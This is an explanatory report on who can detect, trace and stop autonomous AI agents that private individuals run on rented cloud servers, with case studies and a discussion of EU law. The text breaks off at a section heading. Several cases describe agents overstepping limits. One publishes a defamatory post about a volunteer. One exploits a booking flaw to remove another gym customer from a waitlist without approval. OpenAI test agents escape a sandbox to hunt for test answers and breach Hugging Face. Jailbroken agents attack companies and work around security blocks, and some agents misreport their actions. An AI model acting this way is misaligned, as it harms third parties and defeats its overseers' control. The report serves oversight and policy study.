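# Who oversees autonomous AI agents that private individuals run on rented cloud machines

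## How a privately run agent works and who it depends on

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions over many steps with little human direction. Some agents run as a company's product. GitHub's cloud coding agent, for example, edits files and runs tests on machines that GitHub provides, so GitHub can stop it directly. A private person can also assemble an agent from a small rented computer, a free program and paid access to a model. No AI company hosts or supervises that agent, which raises the question of who could stop it if it started sending abusive messages or breaking into other people's servers.

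The most obvious overseer of an agent is its operator, the person who sets it up, pays for it and can switch it off. But the operator may be asleep, may not care, or may want the agent to do harm. The other possible overseers are intermediaries, companies whose services the agent needs but which do not direct it. A cloud host rents out computers over the internet. A model API provider runs a model on its own computers and lets customers' software send it requests through an application programming interface (API). Payment platforms process the payments to both. The websites where the agent acts also matter because the harm often shows up there first.

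### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the program that made this arrangement popular, is agent software. It runs on the operator's machine, calls the model and carries out the model's choices. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it in November 2025. Two months later, he announced its present name in a post. He wrote that it had started as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay", had become Clawd, then Moltbot after Anthropic's lawyers objected, and had gathered over 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users could run it on a laptop, a home machine or a virtual private server (VPS), a rented share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate machine.

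An independent non-profit foundation now looks after the project. OpenAI employs Steinberger and is one of several donors, but donors do not control the work. By default, each copy of OpenClaw sends the foundation a daily update check with the software version and a few facts about the type of machine. The check includes no prompts, keys or machine identifiers, and the operator can turn it off. The maintainers therefore cannot look up what any particular copy is doing, or for whom.

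*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the software into five parts. A gateway receives messages from chat apps and routes them. A runtime assembles each request to the model. A tool layer acts on the model's output by opening web pages, editing files or sending messages. Add-on "skills" extend what the agent can do. Stored sessions carry information from one day to the next.

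These parts work in a loop. A message or a timer starts it, and the runtime sends the model a request. The model, which runs on its provider's computers, replies with text or with a call for a tool, such as one that opens a web page or runs a command. The runtime carries out the call on the rented machine, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model stops calling tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent by this loop, together with access to a model and to tools that act on the surroundings, so the definition covers both commercial products and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines.

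### A typical set-up, step by step

The operator begins by renting a server. OpenClaw's *Hetzner* page, the official guide to installing the software on that German cloud host, lists what is needed: a virtual private server, a way to log in to it, a firewall, credentials for a model and about 20 minutes. The operator receives root access, meaning full administrative control, and installs the software with a few commands. An earlier version of the guide advertised "OpenClaw 24/7 for ~$5". Some hosts have made installation even simpler. DigitalOcean, for example, offers a one-click installation of OpenClaw as an always-on assistant.

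Next, the operator opens an account with a model API provider and copies an API key to the server. The key is a long password that ties each request to a paying account. Using the API can cost far more than renting the machine. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a highly active agent could produce more than 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day, costing around $75.

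The agent then needs its own accounts, typically an email address and a login at a code-hosting site. OpenClaw's earlier guide recommended dedicated accounts, with no personal Apple, Google or password-manager profile on the server. This is sound security because an agent that goes wrong cannot reach the operator's private mail, but it also means that the name on the agent's accounts may not identify the operator. The programmer Simon Willison described a case in which an agent using the GitHub name crabby-rathbun published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Readers saw only the invented name. Agents can also add accounts by themselves. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that one user woke to a phone call from his agent, which he said had registered a phone number without his asking.

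The last step is the schedule. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* page, set-up creates one active job named "Proactive check", which normally wakes the agent every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day. The operator can edit or delete this job and add others, such as a daily search of a website. The operator can then close the laptop, and the server keeps working.

### What stays on the server and what leaves it

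Most of the record stays on the rented machine, where an investigator who could read the disk would find it in one place. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* page places settings, memory files and sessions in a folder there. The folder also holds the keys to the agent's other accounts, along with transcripts that, as OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* page warns, can include private messages, file contents and command output. The same page recommends encrypting the whole disk, which protects the operator from thieves but also makes a seized copy harder to read.

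Each time the agent calls a model, though, it sends a good deal of data off the server. A copy of the documentation in the openskynet repository lists the contents of a call: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the conversation so far, every tool call with its result, and any attachments. OpenClaw's *System prompt* page adds that the software inserts several of the operator's files on every turn, within a size limit. One describes the agent's character, one holds long-term memory, and one, USER.md, describes the operator. A model API provider may therefore receive a description of its customer many times a day without asking for it.

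*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a provider sees only what crosses its own boundary, and sees neither the agent's outside actions nor the server and tools. For OpenClaw this is mostly right but slightly overstated, since the provider does read the command that the model proposed and the result that came back. However, the provider is reading a report written by the operator's software, and a malicious operator can remove or reword material before sending it. The chat service that the operator uses to give instructions also keeps a copy of those messages.

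The prompt contains a short reminder not to seek power or bypass oversight, but OpenClaw describes such text as advisory. The software also has firmer controls, such as requiring the operator to approve commands, but operators can disable them by design.

### The parties and their partial views

The table shows each party's position in this typical set-up. Companies differ, particularly in how carefully they check who their customers are.

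| Party | What it sees | What it knows of the customer's identity | What it can switch off | How easily the operator can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything on the server, for anyone who looks | Own identity | The whole agent | Does not apply |
| Cloud host | Network traffic, mostly encrypted; use of the machine; complaints from outsiders | Sign-up and payment details, login addresses | The server and the customer's account | Easily: many rivals, and a backup restores the agent |
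| Model API provider | The text of each request and reply | Account and payment details, plus whatever the prompts reveal | Access to its models | Very easily by changing a setting; doing without any provider is harder |
| Payment platform | Payer, payee, amount and time | Usually a named account holder | Payments, and so in time the services they pay for | Fairly easily with another card or payment method |
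| Website where the agent acts | The agent's behaviour on that site, and often the harm | A username, an email address, an internet address | The agent's account and access to the site | Easily with a new account or another site |

Suppose an agent floods a small shop's website with requests. The shop's log shows an internet address, and public registers show which cloud host holds it. The owner can send that host an abuse report, a notice that a customer is causing harm through its service, and the host can match the address to an account. If the agent had instead written through an email company or posted on GitHub, the victim would see only that company's service, and tracing the agent would take another step. The log doesn't show which company supplied the model in either case. The model provider has the account and the text of the calls, but it has no reason to pick out this session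 from the many it runs at once.

A cloud host has trouble recognising an agent, because an agent that contacts a remote service and runs commands looks much like any other automated program. Canale and Soulis tested detection on a Windows workstation with 12 artificial agents and a set of harmless programs. Some of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins", which ran the same program as an agent but contacted a service that was not AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin. The researchers' own detector, which also used the identity of the remote service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs, but it caught an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three. The trial was small and used an office-style computer rather than a rented server. However, the detector ran inside the machine, and a host that watches from outside has less information.

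Opinions differ on how far oversight can rely on the model provider. Bollinger and colleagues, drawing on 14 interviews with experts, call traffic to model providers "the single most reliable structural detection point currently available", because advanced reasoning passes through a few companies. They had no confirmed case of an AI system escaping human control to test this against. Canale and Soulis describe how the routes to a model have multiplied. An operator can buy access from the model's developer, from a cloud platform that resells it, or from an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through one account. Relays pass requests on under an unrelated web address. Most agent programs switch between these routes with a single setting, and OpenClaw can move to another provider automatically when one fails.

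An operator can easily replace any one model provider but would find it hard to do without providers altogether. Doing so requires an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* explains how to connect OpenClaw to such models, either through a hosting company or on the operator's own hardware. Using a hosting company only changes which company receives the calls. Only running the model locally removes the provider, and that takes a more powerful computer than a $5 server. Chocron and colleagues find that even malicious operators mostly stay with hosted models because these are capable and convenient.

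Cloud hosts are similarly interchangeable. The OpenClaw documentation lists about a dozen places to run the software, including a free tier at Oracle and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer that can be kept at home. It also recommends regular private backups, which an operator can use to restore the assistant's "mind" on a new machine. If a host deletes the server, that copy of the agent stops, but an operator with a backup that includes the credentials can have another running within the hour.

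### Detecting, identifying and stopping

Outsiders responding to a harmful agent have three separate tasks: detecting the harm, identifying the operator responsible, and stopping the agent by taking away something it cannot work without. The technical part of identifying the operator is attribution, which means linking the agent's observed behaviour to the account or person behind it.

Detecting and containing an agent does not necessarily reveal who runs it. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to trace the traffic to OpenAI. OpenAI had separately noticed odd behaviour in its own evaluation, and the source became clear when the two investigations came together. Both companies were well equipped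 and had staff investigating, while the owner of a small website facing a private operator's agent has far fewer resources.

Investigators can already trace an agent to an account holder by combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders, and this works for a single incident. Chocron and colleagues argue that the problem is volume, because each case needs its own inquiry across several organisations while agents act at machine speed. They support this indirectly, citing the growth in reported software flaws and a market forecast of agent use rather than a count of unsolved agent incidents. Finding the account also does not always identify the person responsible, because the account holder may be another victim. Some operators leave OpenClaw's control panel open to the internet, and an intruder who finds one can read every credential the agent holds and impersonate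 its owner, according to Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site.

The companies an agent depends on can each stop different parts of its activity. A website can end the harm on its own site by closing the agent's account. If the model provider rejects the agent's key, the agent can't choose new actions, but the server stays on, and scripts the agent has already written and scheduled can keep running without a model. If the host cuts off the server, the agent and its scripts both stop, though its accounts on other services remain.

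### Careless, malicious and absent operators

Which response makes sense depends on who, if anyone, is behind the agent.

A careless operator causes harm without intending to. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured price-checking agent that overwhelms another company's service. Experts can lose control of their agents too. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched OpenClaw delete her email in bulk although she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and ran to the computer it was running on. An operator who rents a server cannot physically reach the machine and must log in remotely or use the host's control panel. Careless operators want the agent to stop, so a quick warning may be enough, provided someone knows where to send it.

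A malicious operator will respond to the same warning by moving elsewhere. Amazon's cloud division reported that a Russian-speaking attacker of limited skill had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect the edges of company networks, in at least 55 countries over five weeks. The attacker used one service for most of the planning and a second for help when stuck inside a network. If one had closed the attacker's account, the other would still have been available. To stop someone like this, intermediaries have to cut off service without the operator's help and keep the records investigators will need, and they are more effective when they act together.

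Some agents have no supervisor. *Who Can Say No?*, a 2026 paper on the control of advanced AI, observes that an agent stores its instruction and "keeps running after the person has moved on". In a survey it cites, 82 per cent of organisations had discovered agents running without approval, while only a fifth had a set procedure for retiring them. The figures are rough, because a vendor of control tools paid for the survey, and they cover organisations, not private individuals. An agent can also lack a supervisor from the start. Early in 2026 an attacker tampered with an update to Cline, a coding assistant, and Krebs on Security reports that OpenClaw was installed on thousands of systems without their owners' consent.

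*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a piece of design fiction about agents that outlive their owners, points out that logging, oversight, incident response and liability all depend on the human who deployed the agent. The same is true of real agents, and these safeguards lose the person they depend on when the owner dies or loses interest. Payment sets a crude limit in the typical set-up, because the host and the model provider both expect to be paid, and the agent should stop when the card expires or the credit runs out. Free servers, local models and agents with their own wallets weaken that limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a time limit on each agent, so that an orphaned one shuts down by itself. An employer can impose such a limit on its staff, but a private operator would have to choose to set one.

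A warning about an abandoned agent reaches no one, but a shutdown is likely to last because nobody is there to rebuild the agent. The intermediary seldom knows at the start which kind of operator it is dealing with. A hobbyist on holiday, a fraudster and an owner who has forgotten the server would probably all leave an abuse report unanswered.

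## Reported incidents and who stopped each agent

In 2026, victims, operators and security researchers described several agent incidents in enough detail to work out who noticed the agent, who could have named its operator and who stopped it. Two of the best-known cases involve OpenClaw agents run by private individuals. The intrusion at Hugging Face is included for contrast because the agents belonged to OpenAI.

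### MJ Rathbun, February 2026

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected code from the crabby-rathbun agent because the project wanted contributions from people. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw and used the name MJ Rathbun, looked him up online and published a 1,100-word blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping".

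Shambaugh noticed the post quickly and spent hours that same day drafting a reply. He described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. He had already recognised the account as an AI agent and knew how OpenClaw worked, so he did not mistake the agent's post for the work of an obsessive person who might hurt him. But he could not find out who ran the agent, which he called "untraceable".

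GitHub and the companies that supplied the server and the models could probably have traced the agent through their account records. The operator later said that they had switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. This would have made the agent's activity harder for any provider to recognise, but each could still have looked up the account behind the requests it received.

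A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub. The record shows actions at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 continuous hours from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. The agent published its attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. One person is unlikely to have performed these actions by hand, but the pattern is weaker evidence against an operator having sent a single instruction, because that would leave no gap in the record.

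The agent went on submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. Shambaugh asked its owner to come forward, anonymously if they wished, and to prove ownership by posting an agreed key from one of the agent's accounts. The operator came forward anonymously but did not explain why they had kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and by the time he wrote about the exchange, its GitHub account was no longer active. The agent had published a description of its configuration under the title "Before The Lights Go Out", which suggests that the operator planned the shutdown.

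Shambaugh also asked GitHub not to delete the account, because he wanted a public record of what had happened. Deleting an account can remove evidence that the victim needs.

### The operator's statement and Shambaugh's odds

The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They told it to find and fix bugs and submit the fixes, to set its own timed reminders for nearly everything, and to keep a blog so they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. Most of their own messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reaction to the attack, they told it to "act more professional".

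The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. Taken literally, one line of the denial is an admission that they told the agent "what to say or how to respond", but a "not" is probably missing, since the sentences on either side are both denials.

The operator also released the agent's "soul" document, the file that describes its character. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to not back down when right and to support free speech. It contained no instruction to do harm and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, so a model provider looking for such tricks would have found nothing to flag.

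In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh weighed three explanations and put 75 per cent odds on the agent having written and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it. He argued that the agent already had its blog and GitHub tools set up, and that it produced long, researched posts faster than a person could, with invented facts in them. Its prose had the usual marks of AI writing, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not fit a prankster, and the attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was monitoring the site.

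Within that 75 per cent, he left open how the agent got its character. The operator may have written a combative document and neglected the consequences, or the agent may have gradually become combative by editing its own file, as OpenClaw's default text invites it to. The operator said they did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech first appeared, and that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for agents, early on.

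Shambaugh put the probability that the operator had ordered or approved the attack at 20 per cent. Nobody could verify the statement or the soul document, there were no logs beyond GitHub's, and the operator could have sent instructions at any point in the 59 hours. Waiting six days and then staying anonymous did not look like remorse. Someone had also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, which suggested a possible profit motive, though Shambaugh suspected opportunists were behind it. He gave the remaining 5 per cent to a human pretending to be an AI, because no agent had done anything like this before and an early study from Tsinghua University had attributed an estimated 54 per cent of activity on Moltbook to people posing as bots.

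These are one well-informed victim's judgements. Most of the evidence for choosing between the 75 per cent explanation and the 20 per cent one comes from the operator or from inferences about motive, and only the server and the model providers' records could settle the question. The AI Incident Database's public entry on the case, *Incident 1373*, lists the operator and the model as unidentified and links to six reports. Shambaugh wrote four of them. Another is a retraction by the news site Ars Technica, whose reporter had used AI and published invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh, and the last is an article by someone else.

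### The gym booking, August 2026

The second case became public on 10 August 2026, when ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who works in the AI industry. He had asked his OpenClaw agent to book his morning gym classes. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the agent found a way around the booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the top of the list. It then told Andrew that he had moved from fourth to third.

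Andrew learned of the removal from that message. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* adds that he asked the agent to undo it, but the agent replied that it could not add the person back. The customer who lost a place may have seen only that the booking was gone.

The operator would probably have been easy to identify, since the agent was booking classes for a member whose name the gym already had. But the gym would first have had to notice the cancellation, which its software accepted as a normal request. Willison (2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's systems handled the text in which the agent described the flaw and what it had done. Anthropic supplied only the model, although Engadget calls it the company behind the agent. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had answered Engadget's request for comment.

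Nobody stopped this agent in time, because a single request did the damage. Shutting it down afterwards would have protected only the next person on the list. Andrew told reporters that he took the incident as a warning to use the software responsibly. The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the public on cyber security, said that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026). Its advice concerns how people set agents up.

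A careless operator can also be the first victim. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used OpenClaw to send himself a news digest every morning. After he gave it access to his iMessage account, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. Boyd was almost certain to notice, and because the messages came from his own account, recipients knew whom to contact. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, had its own accounts, so Shambaugh had nobody to contact.

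### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face began with an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into computer systems. The test used agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but on 8 July agents got out through a flaw in a piece of internal software. They looked for the answers to the test, reasoned that Hugging Face might have them, and entered its production systems on 11 July. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites findings by the evaluation group METR that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that 700 joined the attack.

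Of the two companies' security teams, Hugging Face's was the first to notice the break-in and treat it as an attack. Its monitoring software, which uses AI to sort security alerts, linked several signals and flagged the activity. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the company's corrected timings. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems, and the company cut off access on 13 July.

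Hugging Face did not know whom it had cut off when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the agents, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight. It therefore could not tell which provider to ask, if there was one. Its investigators tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. The investigators ran an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

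OpenAI had been in a much better position to notice, and it had missed earlier chances. Its technical report on the incident describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents misusing internal software during the same kind of test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, the company took the compromised software offline, but it resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet on 8 July.

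On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in its own test, but they did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

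Attribution came a week after Hugging Face blocked the agents, and it depended on both companies having kept records that could be matched. Blocking the agents ended the harm to Hugging Face, but the activity continued. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests were still gaining control of more of OpenAI's own network. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) correctly credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, but only OpenAI could stop it at the source.

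The agents had also passed through other companies' services, using one account for storage, another as a relay, and public sites for sharing text and taking screenshots. OpenAI itself traced these uses and told the owners. By 26 September, it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A private operator is unlikely to keep the logs needed to trace such activity or to write to everyone affected. The people responsible also met an unusually friendly response. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told reporters he saw no malicious intent, although the case would raise questions about liability, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

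### Operators who exposed themselves

Malicious operators do not answer appeals like Shambaugh's. In several cases from 2026, researchers learned about such operators because the operators had left their own files open to the internet.

Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, reports the longest of these incidents. An agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre. It ran on DeepSeek Flash with a prompt of about 78,000 characters that instructed the model to treat any refusal as a malfunction. The security firm Malbear Labs found the attacker's working folder, which contained more than 70 session transcripts, during a routine search for exposed directories. The operator had set the targets and then mostly sent messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". The victims' security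 software blocked the agent twice. Both times the agent changed its approach without instructions, and once it wrote a replacement for the blocked tool.

Malbear concluded that the operator was probably of Chinese origin but did not name them. Mascellino mentions no cloud host or model provider that intervened. It is unclear whether any provider could have done so, since DeepSeek has released an open-weight Flash model. The account of the damage rests largely on the agent's own reports, and Malbear did not say whether it had checked them with the victims.

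Later in November the security company SOCRadar described an attacker in a similar position. According to ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026), a low-skilled French-speaking operator spent nine days directing an agent called Hermes against more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. He stole an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls. SOCRadar could reconstruct this because he had left his server's home folder open. He had typed 1,801 orders, or about 200 a day, so Hermes had far closer human direction than MJ Rathbun. If someone had closed his model account, he could hardly have continued by hand, because he reportedly had trouble even finding the agent's output.

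Two cases from July came to light through the operators' own files. The security company CloudSEK used material from one operator's working directory to describe how he targeted cryptocurrency firms with a fleet of agents. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* reports that Hunt.io, another security company, archived three open directories between 9 and 13 July and found logs of an agent exploring the ministry's computers. That agent's operator had switched off the prompts that ask a human to approve dangerous commands.

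A malicious agent that works in public is easier to spot. In February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw began probing well-known software projects for weaknesses in their automated build systems. The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude and asked for cryptocurrency donations. StepSecurity dates the activity from 21 February to 2 March. Boost Security Labs' *MegaGame10418* identifies the software as OpenClaw and puts the main attacks within about 37 hours. Boost's monitoring detected the preparations before the attacks began. Boost later linked hackerbot-claw to a throwaway account that had tried the same technique a month earlier, but both accounts used invented names.

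Pillar Security reports that the account and its web domains have since gone offline. GitHub and the domain companies may have removed them, or the operator may have. Pillar also found that neither of the two donation wallets had ever received a payment, so someone other than donors was presumably covering the agent's costs.

### Providers that acted first

Model API providers sometimes act before any outsider complains publicly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company says it identified and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them used ten rented Amazon machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

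The attackers also stole a target's AI API keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so those requests came from a victim's account. Cutting off the key would have stopped the attackers from using it, but would have done little to help an investigator identify them.

Google acted much faster in a case where any harm was to Google itself. VentureBeat reported that the company suddenly locked out OpenClaw users, including some who paid $250 a month, for running the software through subscriptions priced for ordinary consumer use. In *WORD OF CAUTION*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer from a small organisation says Google froze his entire cloud account within 12 hours of his testing OpenClaw with its Gemini models on 31 March 2026. He accepted that he had broken the terms of service, but complained that the freeze also cut him off from his other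 work and his backups.

This is one customer's complaint, and he does not describe the agent harming anyone. It shows what a company can do when it supplies both the model and the servers, has the customer's billing details, and is looking for this behaviour. It also shows how such a broad measure can hurt a customer who was only experimenting.

### Who stopped each agent

The table compares the cases for which the accounts say most about the response.

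| Case | Who noticed first | Who could identify the operator | What ended or limited the activity | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | The victim | GitHub, the host and the model providers, from account details | The operator, apparently, after a public appeal | About six days after the attack |
| Gym booking | The operator, from the agent's message | Probably the gym, from its membership records | Nothing; the removal was already complete | One request |
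| Hugging Face intrusion | The victim's monitoring, for the break-in itself | OpenAI, once the companies compared evidence | Hugging Face on its own systems, then OpenAI at the source | About two and a half days inside Hugging Face; 12 days from escape to the end of the tests |
| hackerbot-claw | Security companies | GitHub, as far as its account details were genuine | Account and domains went offline; unclear who removed them | About ten days |
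| European telecom attack | Researchers searching for open folders | Unclear | Security software blocked single steps; no known shutdown | More than two weeks |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Anthropic, by its own account | Unclear; a stolen key pointed to a victim | Anthropic, for the use of its models | About three weeks for one stolen key |
| OpenClaw test on Google Cloud | Google | Google, from the customer's account | Google | Within 12 hours |

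Victims who noticed an agent could seldom switch it off. Shambaugh could answer the attack but needed the operator's cooperation to end it, and Hugging Face could only defend its own systems. Companies that could cut off an agent acted quickly when they found a breach of their terms in their own records. In the MJ Rathbun case, the harm was a blog post about a stranger, written with several companies' models, and none of those companies had an obvious reason to look for it.

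The durations are hard to compare. Some run from the first harmful act, others cover only the period for which researchers have logs, and the telecom attack may have continued after Malbear found the folder. A short duration also doesn't mean oversight worked, as the gym case shows.

### What case reports leave out

The published cases are a skewed sample of what agents do, because harm gets reported when someone can see it and wants to talk about it. Shambaugh had a blog and the knowledge to investigate, and Andrew was willing to tell journalists about his own agent. Timing also helped the gym story get coverage. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) covered it alongside a run of far more serious disclosures that summer, and Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) introduced it with a remark that autonomous attacks were in fashion. In a quieter month, a lost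 place on a gym waiting list might have gone unreported. The malicious cases are also biased, because a search for open folders finds only operators careless enough to leave one.

Reports of AI agent incidents often get details wrong. Wang and colleagues collected 253 reported incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source available. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and in two the source contradicted the report. According to one headline, for instance, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error.

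Agents' own accounts are no more reliable, since some agents have misreported their actions. That matters for the gym case, where the public evidence is mostly Andrew's recollection and the agent's messages to him.

The same catalogue includes 72 incidents in which agents caused harm in real use, and Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of them. In those 62, the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, much as Andrew's agent did. The researchers had kept only incidents they could usefully replay and had excluded any that a malicious owner caused. The figure is therefore informative about accidents, but it can't be used to compare their number with that of deliberate attacks by an agent's own operator.

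The cases also do not establish an incident rate. The number of incidents in that narrowed pool rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, more people may be running them, or journalists may be paying more attention. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many agents were running and for how long, but no central register records this for privately run agents.

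Successful interventions are probably the hardest to see. A cloud host that shuts down a server and closes the account after a complaint has little reason to announce it, and the operator has even less. Hosts could be stopping many harmful agents every week without any news coverage.

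## What the law requires of operators and intermediaries

Neither EU nor US law generally requires a cloud host to find out whether its customers run agents or what those agents do. A host's duties mostly begin when somebody tells it about a particular harm. The laws on hacking, defamation and negligence apply to operators as they do to everyone else. But liability under many of those laws depends on what the operator knew or intended, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own.

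Nobody can sue an AI agent itself. Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, points out in Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) that software has no legal personality. He compares an OpenClaw user to a principal in agency law, who is bound by what another person does on their behalf. The comparison is loose, because a victim can also sue a human agent who does wrong, but someone harmed by an AI agent has to pursue the operator or one of the companies involved.

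Some companies' contracts make operators responsible for their agents. Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear* reports that after Meta bought Moltbook, the social network for agents, it introduced terms that make users "solely responsible" for their agents and for "any actions or omissions". The clause helps Meta in a dispute with a user but does much less for an outsider whom the agent harms, because the outsider is not a party to the contract and still doesn't know the user's name.

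### The AI Act and the hobbyist

The EU AI Act covers agents, though it has no separate category for them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically count as an "AI system", so the rules for AI systems apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

The Act's term for someone who uses an AI system is "deployer". Its broader term, "operator", also includes providers, importers and distributors (Article 3(8)). Article 3(4) defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except "in the course of a personal non-professional activity" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Article 2(10) exempts individuals from the deployer's obligations if their use is "purely" personal and non-professional (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*, with the 2026 amendments).

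Andrew, who wanted his gym classes booked, therefore had no obligations as a deployer. A freelancer who used the same software to answer clients would be a deployer. MJ Rathbun's operator is harder to classify, because the project was an unpaid experiment but the agent worked in public and dealt with strangers. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* treats the boundary between personal and professional use as needing interpretation, and the European Commission's *Recital 13* repeats the wording of the exclusion without clarifying where that boundary lies.

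Data protection law has a similar exemption, for "purely personal or household" activity, and the EU's Court of Justice has read it narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court refused it to a Swedish parish volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public web page. Judges could read the AI Act's exemption just as narrowly, but "non-professional" describes the reason for an activity, not the size of its audience, so the better reading probably leaves MJ Rathbun's operator outside the Act. Given *Lindqvist*, however, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may well apply to anyone whose agent researches a named person and publishes the results.

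The exclusion also covers only deployers, and a hobbyist who writes an agent from scratch might be a "provider". Article 3(3) includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, and under Article 3(11) that can mean putting it into service for their own use. A provider's duties under Article 50 include designing a system that talks to people so that they know they are dealing with AI. This reading would apply more readily to people who write their own scripts than to most OpenClaw users, since installing OpenClaw involves little or no development. It is a literal reading, and a regulator with limited staff would have little reason to test it on a hobbyist.

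Losing the exclusion would not change much for most operators. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, meaning certain safety-related products and systems intended for eight listed areas such as education and justice. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly rules out high-risk uses, and a bare disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough. That could affect the makers of all-purpose agent software, including open-source software, which Article 2(12) exempts only if it is not high-risk and does not fall under Article 50 or the Act's prohibitions. Hobbyists would still have no duty to monitor their agents.

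### When the agent acted without instructions

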